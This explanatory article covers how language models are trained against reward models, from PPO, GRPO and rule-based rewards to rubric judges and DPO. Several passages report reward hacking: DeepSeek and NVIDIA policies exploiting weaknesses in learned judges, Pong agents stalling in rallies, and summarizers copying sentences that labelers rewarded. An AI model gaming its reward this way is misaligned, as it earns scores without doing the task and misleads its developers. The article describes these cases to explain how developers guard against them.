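# Language Models as Reward Models, Separate or Built In

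## How a language model is trained on a reward

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Companies that build chatbots use these scores in training. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, and often starts as a copy of the one it scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this arrangement as the standard one. Other researchers have proposed removing the separate reward model and computing the reward from the model being trained.

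### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09.

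Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training program runs through a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. The RLHF Book gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with news items, a search string and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

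Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text consists of prompts followed by good answers. For this step in training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

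Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training on demonstrations narrows the gap, but it teaches the model to reproduce one particular answer, token by token. A score for the whole answer can add what demonstrations leave out, which is information about which of two passable answers is better and what to avoid. Scores also suit tasks where people can compare results but can't write a formula for success. In the InstructGPT evaluations, labelers liked plain GPT-3's answers least. Adding examples to the prompt helped, training on demonstrations helped more, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward helped most. Labelers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

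### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of policy. A round begins with a prompt from a dataset. The policy samples an answer, a reward model or some other scorer returns a number for it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights. Lambert writes the core of the update as

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where π is the policy's probability for the answer and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The factor Ψ measures how good the answer was. If it is positive the answer becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less. Then the policy writes new answers and the process repeats, often for thousands of batches.

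Using the raw score for Ψ works badly because scores from a small sample of answers are noisy. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score on that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. An answer that scores 0.6 on a prompt where 0.8 is typical has an advantage of −0.2 and becomes less likely, even though its score was positive.

Nothing so far keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and a penalty for moving away from it. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the reward becomes

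R = r − β log(policy / reference)

Here r is the score, "policy" and "reference" are the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose r is 1.5, β is 0.1, and the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write this answer. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and R is 1.0. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty.

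Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, since scores for very different text may be unreliable. Finally, it preserves qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as coherence. In one of their experiments, the reward was a known function, a classifier's estimate of whether a passage reads like a positive review, so there were no human preferences to misjudge. Optimizing that score without the penalty would still have produced incoherent text, because the score measured only sentiment.

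The penalty is less common than it was, and Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now switch it off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its reasoning model of the same name, reports keeping the penalty but giving it a weight, β, of only 0.001. The latest policy also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

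### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers usually derive the reward r from people's comparisons of texts, because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

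To turn pairs into scores, reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has an underlying strength and that preferences reflect those strengths with some noise. If the reward model gives scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, so the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the scores harder toward the correct order.

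The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out that scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a single score from such a model has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Disagreement among labelers also limits what the formula can recover, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

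A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but this loss requires a single number per answer. The common solution is to add a scalar head, a small layer that converts the model's internal representation at the last token into one number after the model has read the prompt and the answer.

### The value model, PPO and GRPO

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. This is called the credit assignment problem. One way to address it is with a value model, a network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward the finished one will get. If its prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when a certain token appears, that token has an advantage of 0.3 in the simplest calculation. A reward model scores a finished answer by a standard it learned beforehand, while the value model predicts that score and has to keep learning during the run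 because the policy keeps changing. The prediction is hard because the score normally arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model writing a long chain of reasoning may revise or contradict its early steps, so the first half of an answer is weak evidence of how it will end.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using a value model to supply the advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* so that several updates could safely reuse one batch of samples. For each token, PPO divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 and the token has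 no further effect on the update. If its advantage was negative, PPO still pushes the probability back down. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit, called clipping, and −0.39 with no limit on the change. Language-model training often uses both clipping, to limit the change in each round, and the KL penalty, to limit drift over the whole run.

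Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the policy write 64 answers to each question and used the group's average score as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With 16 answers of which 8 are correct, scored 1 or 0, a correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all or none are correct, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the question contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL term. GRPO's drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a learned value model can give different tokens different advantages, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points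 out.

It is less clear how much the value model helps in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of a parameter that controls how far the value model's forecasts stand in for the actual reward. It nearly matched GRPO once the developers tuned that parameter so that the forecasts served only as a baseline. The comparison covers one model and one task, and the company that invented GRPO ran it, but it suggests that the forecasts were too inaccurate to help much. GRPO does not remove the reward model, which is easily confused with the value model. Shao and colleagues still trained a reward model, from their own 7-billion-parameter base model, to score the answers.

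### Rewards computed by rules

For some tasks, a short program can score the model's output. In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, the program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and ran its code against a set of tests. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The training used no reward model, and no supervised fine-tuning preceded it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant method for teaching models to reason after pretraining.

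DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models. The company had observed that in large runs they are susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a great deal of computing.

Rules cannot score every kind of answer, however. The training set excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically, and no simple rule can determine whether a letter is tactful. The finished DeepSeek-R1 was therefore trained with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, interprets the order of the stages as deliberate,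 with rules first to build up fragile reasoning skills safely, then learned preferences once those skills were firm.

### Three meanings of "separate"

A full PPO run uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. All four are often derived from the same pretrained model, so calling the reward model "separate" can mean several things.

A separate reward model can have a different architecture from the policy. The review classifier in the sentiment experiment, for example, was a small network built only for that task. Most reward models, however, have nearly the same architecture as the policy. Ziegler and colleagues added a scalar head, a linear function of 1,280 numbers, to the version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model likewise had the architecture of DeepSeek-R1 plus a head.

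More often, "separate" means a second copy of the same pretrained model with its own weights. The two copies start out nearly identical, then diverge as the policy trains on rewards and the reward model trains on preference pairs. The two models can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion weights with a reward model of 6 billion from the same GPT-3 family, partly to save computing and partly because training the larger reward model could be unstable.

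A reward model can also be just a role, in which the same weights write an answer and then judge it. A language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge, not a new layer. To label the pairs of answers for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek showed each pair four times to its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, with the two answers in random order, and averaged the verdicts. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), Qwen3-14B reads each answer beside a reference solution and gives it a mark from 1 to 10, which serves directly as the reward for GRPO. Both judges write their verdicts as text, but their weights are separate from the policy's and stay fixed as the policy learns. When a model grades itself, it uses the same weights for both tasks, so an update that changes how it answers can also change how it grades.

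Most of the dispute is over whether the reward should come from a second copy of the model with its own weights or from the same weights as the policy, and the architecture is seldom disputed.

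## The case for a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning uses far more scores than people can supply. An agent learning to play a video game may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what their agents did. A second network learned from these judgments and scored everything else. The researchers estimated that this "separate reward model" reduced the human feedback needed about a thousandfold.

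### Small networks trained from scratch

The agents played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward network scored each moment of a clip, and the total for each clip went into the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers also assumed that one choice in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

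The reward networks were tiny by present standards. The robot networks had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari networks had four small image-processing layers followed by one layer of 64 units. None were pretrained. The reward was the average of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons.

With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward of each task. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. But the method also worked for goals nobody had expressed as a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

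These reward networks had their own weights and kept learning from new comparisons that people made between clips during training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison at the start, the results were poor, and the network captured only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### Starting from a language model

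A small network can learn from scratch that a robot should move to the right, but a few thousand comparisons are not enough to teach it English. Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from GPT-2's weights because the reward model "needs to understand language". Only the scalar head began with random weights.

This meant that simple tasks needed few labels. In one experiment, the policy continued passages from novels, and labelers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. After training with 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred the policy to the original model on 88% of passages. Training with 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that pretrained models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. Summarization was more demanding, and they collected up to 60,000 labels for it.

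### The attempt to share one network

The reward model and the policy both started as the same GPT-2, so Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep them as one network with two heads. One head would produce next-token probabilities and the other the score.

Using one network as both policy and reward model seemed promising for three reasons. Practice at writing might improve the internal representation that the score depends on. A reward model that improved along with the policy might remain strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Sharing would also reduce computation, because one pass through the network could serve both purposes.

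Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train one network as both policy and reward model. The attempts failed, and they blame the imbalance in the data. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and an answer, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human labels. Because the policy's updates keep changing the shared weights, the network needs continued training on scoring or it will get worse at it. Training on one label per episode would mean going through the whole set of labels about 33 times. A network that sees the same examples so often tends to overfit, memorizing them instead of learning what makes an answer good. With separate networks, Ziegler and colleagues went through the labels only once to avoid this. Ouyang and colleagues later found that even a few extra passes over their comparisons clearly made the reward model worse on new examples.

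This is evidence for separation, but narrow evidence. Ziegler and colleagues describe the failure in two paragraphs, give no measurements, and hope that later work will overcome it. The problem was a shortage of human labels for training a new scoring layer. A method with plentiful labels, or one that needs no such layer, might not have this problem.

A year later, another OpenAI team found that sharing weights could also harm the policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the value model its own weights because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

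### From online to batched labeling

In their main summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels online, with people judging the newest policy's summaries while training continued. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original GPT-2 with a new random layer. If the labelers fell behind, the policy's training paused.

Online labeling kept the reward model up to date with the kind of text the policy was writing. Labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles when compared with those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on summaries by the original model. On the simpler task of continuing a passage in a given style, online labeling made no difference.

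However, the online system was hard to run. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. The researchers often had to switch to offline training for a while to find a bug. The labeling company also had to return judgments very quickly, and by the time it identified a careless labeler, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model.

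The summaries were worse as a result. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Yet labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had not intended this, and they suspect that labelers favored copied sentences because these are quick to check for accuracy. Because labels arrived continuously, nobody noticed the problem in time.

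Ziegler and colleagues recommended labeling in batches instead. The developer collects a batch of comparisons, trains the reward model on them, freezes it, and trains the policy against it. The new policy then generates the answers for the next batch. Each batch can take as long as quality control requires, and the developer can work on the reward model without running the rest of the system.

Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, and checked the labelers' choices against their own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The reward model started as a copy of a model that had already learned to write summaries, with a randomly initialized linear layer on top, whereas the earlier reward model had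 started from a plain pretrained model.

The results were much better than in 2019. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large trained only on demonstrations. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the preference for the trained policies by about five percentage points.

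InstructGPT extended the procedure from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. A developer can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

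### Advantages of keeping the two apart

A frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed target, so if the average score rises during training, the policy's answers must have changed. When a grader changes with every update, a higher score could also mean the grader has become more lenient. But a fixed target goes out of date as the policy's answers change, as the Pong experiments showed. The KL penalty and new batches of labels reduce this problem but don't remove it.

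Developers can also test a separate reward model before they use it to train a language model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. So most of what they had learned also applied to other labelers. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries that people or programs had deliberately altered. They also found that it predicted human preferences better than ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

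Such tests do not catch mistakes in how the training program uses the scores. In work by Ziegler and colleagues, a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the policy toward the worst possible score while it still wrote natural English. Labelers were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after the run had finished.

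A separate reward model can also be reused. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, which made the effect of policy size easier to see. They also used it to choose among versions of their supervised models, because its scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of prediction error did. When two of them each spent an hour looking for the best instructions to put in front of a prompt to plain GPT-3, they used the reward model to pick the winner.

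Finally, a developer can choose the size of a separate reward model. OpenAI used a small one to train InstructGPT. A reward model as large as the largest policy might have predicted the labelers' choices more accurately, but in early experiments the small one led to equally strong policies.

### Judgments from other models

These advantages don't require people to make the judgments, or the developer to train the model that judges. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the AI company Anthropic describes training an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to decide which of two answers was better. These decisions replaced human labels in training a reward model. Anthropic wanted to make the principles behind the assistant's behavior easier to see, and to save time by not having to collect new human labels whenever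 the objective changed.

Developers can also train a smaller judge on labels from stronger models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this because medium-sized models often have trouble following complicated grading instructions. Several frontier models first grade a set of sample answers, and the researchers keep the median grade on each criterion. If three models give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, so the outlier has no effect. The judge then learns by reinforcement learning to reproduce these grades in a valid format. It supplies rewards to a policy only after this training.

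The grading instructions in such systems are often a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes the rubric, labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. An essential criterion might be a safety check without which the answer is worthless, while an optional one might concern style.

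*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows how a rubric becomes a reward. The judge reads the question, the answer and a single criterion, then replies "yes", "part" or "no". The training program computes a weighted sum of the results. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge replies "yes", "part" and "no" respectively. If "part" earns half credit, the answer gets 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 points out of 10. The instructions for writing these rubrics warn against criteria that a policy could satisfy with templates, keywords or extra length.

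These systems can use different models as the policy, the rubric writer and the judge. *MatrixReward* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,560 prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria for each prompt, and a larger Qwen model judges the answers. The larger Qwen model also grades the final benchmarks, which weakens the evidence, because a policy that had learned only to produce answers this judge scores highly would do well in both training and testing.

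*Rubricon* (2026) has a similar weakness, because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores the policy both in training and in the final test. As a safeguard, the test uses rubrics written by experts instead of the automatically generated ones. Policies trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher on health questions than those trained on a rival method's rubrics.

A developer can also use a reward model that somebody else has trained, such as one from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which *Skill-RM* (2026) cites. People and AI systems worked together to select the preference data for that series.

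### What NVIDIA and DeepSeek use now

Reinforcement learning with rewards from rules or rubrics is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). For answers that rules cannot check, NVIDIA and DeepSeek now use generative judges, which write out their verdicts, according to recent technical reports from both companies. Of the two, only NVIDIA gives the judge its own weights.

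At first, NVIDIA built its judges from another company's model. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that it had trained to compare every pair of answers to a prompt, so eight answers would require 28 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a judge that started from the same Qwen model and learned from human preferences, including votes from a public website where people compare chatbots. This judge could also follow written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide the policy's behavior on matters such as safety and its own identity.

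The judge was one of several sources of reward for Nemotron 3 Super. The main stage of reinforcement learning combined 21 environments, including mathematics, programming, safety and chat. In one instruction-following task the reward came from a fixed rubric, and in software engineering it came from running tests on the policy's code. NVIDIA used the judge throughout the main stage and again in a final stage for human preferences.

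NVIDIA then replaced the Qwen judge for its largest model, which has 550 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reason before giving a score helped, but many failures remained. NVIDIA therefore trained a new judge from a supervised fine-tuned copy of Ultra, with more training data. It increased size and data together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Still, this counts against the earlier finding that a reward model of 6 billion weights was good enough for a policy of 175 billion. Developers can still choose a small reward model, but it may be a poor choice for a strong policy.

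The Ultra judge reads two answers, scores each and ranks them. NVIDIA trained the policy in several rounds, and after each one it looked for weaknesses and collected prompts that targeted them. Because the judge follows written principles, the developers could change what it rewarded without retraining it. This gives a separate reward model much of the flexibility that Anthropic sought from written principles in 2022.

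A reward model can also influence a policy that it never scores. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nemotron 3.5 Super learned partly from specialized teacher models, one of which had been trained on human preferences. Super, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the token's advantage is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. This stage requires no reward model. The preference-trained teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

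DeepSeek has put most of its recent effort into tasks whose answers it can check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes automated systems that produce tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. The company introduced no new training algorithm for this model and attributes essentially all the improvement to larger, more varied and more checkable data.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses a separate reward model with a scalar head for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. One network now does both jobs, which Ziegler and colleagues could not achieve in 2019, though DeepSeek's network gives its judgments as text and needs no new scoring layer.

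## The case for reading the reward from the model's own probabilities

DeepSeek's combined network has to write out a verdict before a program can turn it into a score. But a language model also assigns a probability to every answer, and several research groups have tried using these probabilities as the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy trained on preference pairs can also serve as its own reward model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made the stronger claim that a model already contains a reward once it has learned to predict the next token, before anyone has labeled any preferences.

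### The best policy for a given reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as the standard method, which is a high average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Reinforcement learning works toward the best policy for this goal by trial and error. The best policy also has an exact formula:

best policy(answer) = reference(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

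Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward r. The result is then divided by Z, the sum of these products over every possible answer to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The factor is exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for B. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.8 for A and 1.48 for B, which add up to Z = 2.28. Dividing by Z, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65.

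To prove that no policy does better, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the goal as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the one in the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second lowers the total unless the two policies are identical.

The formula is of little direct use for real text because nobody can compute Z. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ answers of just ten tokens.

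### From the formula to a loss

DPO avoids computing Z by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β log(best policy / reference) + β log Z

In the example with two answers, the first term is 0.118 for B and −0.082 for A. Both are below the true rewards by β log Z, which is 0.082. The difference between them is still 0.2, the same as between the true rewards.

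The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels, and the probability that people prefer the chosen answer becomes

P = σ(β log(policy / reference) for the chosen answer − β log(policy / reference) for the rejected answer)

DPO replaces the best policy in the formula with the policy being trained, then minimizes −log P over the preference pairs. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward, β log(policy / reference), in place of the scalar head's output.

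Suppose β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, so its reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected answer has log-probabilities of −45 and −44, so its reward is −0.1. The difference is 0.3, which gives a predicted preference of σ(0.3) = 0.574 and a loss of 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every reward is zero, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

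Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update depends on how wrong the current prediction is. In the example, the model gives the wrong choice a probability of 0.426, and this number scales the update. If the reward gap were 3 instead of 0.3, the number would be only 0.047, and the pair would hardly affect the weights. When Rafailov and colleagues left this scaling out, the policy could degenerate.

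The loss doesn't depend on how likely the preferred answer is in absolute terms. If the preferred answer's log-probability under the policy fell to −43 and the rejected answer's fell to −48, the rewards would be −0.1 and −0.4 and the loss would be unchanged. DPO can therefore make a preferred answer less likely than it was at the start, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

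Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can express the same preferences as an ordinary reward model. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so they count as equivalent. Every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form β log(policy / reference), provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the right policy.

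### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO trains the policy without first fitting a separate reward model. It also doesn't sample answers from the policy during training, so it needs no value model, and the procedure resembles supervised fine-tuning on preference pairs.

Reading the reward from the model's own probabilities still requires preference data and a reference model. Someone has to decide which of two answers is better, and the reference model provides the second probability in each ratio. Because the implicit reward compares the trained model with the reference model, scoring a new answer requires the weights of both.

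Ideally, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, but developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference, so that the dataset's text is not too improbable under it.

Because DPO does not sample from the policy during training, the policy learns only from the answers in the dataset, and any new mistakes it makes after a few thousand updates go uncorrected. The training of Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents had a similar lack of fresh comparisons. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling from the new policy, labeling those answers and running DPO again, but this brings back some of the work that DPO saved.

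Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion weights. In one task, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO got the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It did better than PPO even when PPO could use the classifier's scores. Both methods pursue the same goal, and PPO had the true reward in that comparison, so DPO's advantage came from better optimization.

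On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. The evidence from dialogue is weaker, because the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a plain base model with 2.8 billion weights. DPO did about as well as the substitute they used, which was to sample 128 answers and keep the one a reward model scored highest.

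A trained DPO policy can also score answers it didn't write, although *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that these scores generalize less well than those from a scalar head. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the implicit reward can also be split into a reward for each token.

### A reward from next-token training

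Li and colleagues want to do without preference pairs as well. Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behavior. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text.

Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The situation at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each action has an action value, or Q-value, which is the reward for that token plus the expected reward from the rest of the text. They assume that the writers choose each token with a probability proportional to exp(Q / α). The writers therefore favor tokens with high values, and a larger α makes their choices more varied.

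One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-values that make the writers' actual choices most probable under this rule. Pretraining a language model involves the same calculation. The model's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The same exponential rule turns the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the logits to make the actual next token more probable. The two problems have the same solution, so the logits can be read as Q-values.

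The reward then follows by subtraction. If Q is the reward for this token plus the value of what comes after, the reward is Q minus the value of what comes after:

r(token) = Q(token) − V(next situation), where V = α log Σ exp(Q / α), summed over all possible next tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and writes an answer of two tokens, with α = 1. At the first step the logits are 2.0 and 1.0, and the model writes the token with the higher logit. At the second step they are 1.0 and 0.0, and it writes the same token again. The value of the second situation is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, so the first token's reward is 2.0 − 1.31 = 0.69. Nothing follows the second token, so its reward is its full logit of 1.0. The answer's total reward is 1.69.

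Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. When they add it up over an answer, nearly all the values cancel, and what remains is

total reward = α log(probability of the answer) + V(prompt)

In the example, each token has a log-probability of −0.31 and the value of the prompt is 2.31, which again gives 1.69. The value of the prompt is the same for every answer to it, so the endogenous reward is always higher for the answer that the model was more likely to write. The derivation contributes a reason to think that this simple score measures quality.

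The rewards for single tokens are less well defined. Adding 1 to both logits at the second step changes none of the model's probabilities, but it lowers the first token's reward to −0.31 and raises the second's to 2.0. Li and colleagues point out that many reward functions explain the same behavior. Shifts like this don't affect which policy is best, but they mean next-token training alone can't determine each token's reward.

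The theory also covers some generative judges. If the text consists of a question, an answer and the query "Is the answer correct?", the probability that the next token is "Yes" is an endogenous reward for that one-token response. Li and colleagues take this to justify such judges, which had previously been based on intuition. The same model can assign very different probabilities to writing a wrong answer and to calling that answer correct, so the reward can depend heavily on the prompt.

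### The two theorems and their assumptions

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, names two assumptions behind the result. The first is that adding a token to a text always leads to the same next situation, which is true by definition. The second, on which the result mostly depends, is that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts. The theorems assume that these writers followed some true reward and chose tokens by the exponential rule.

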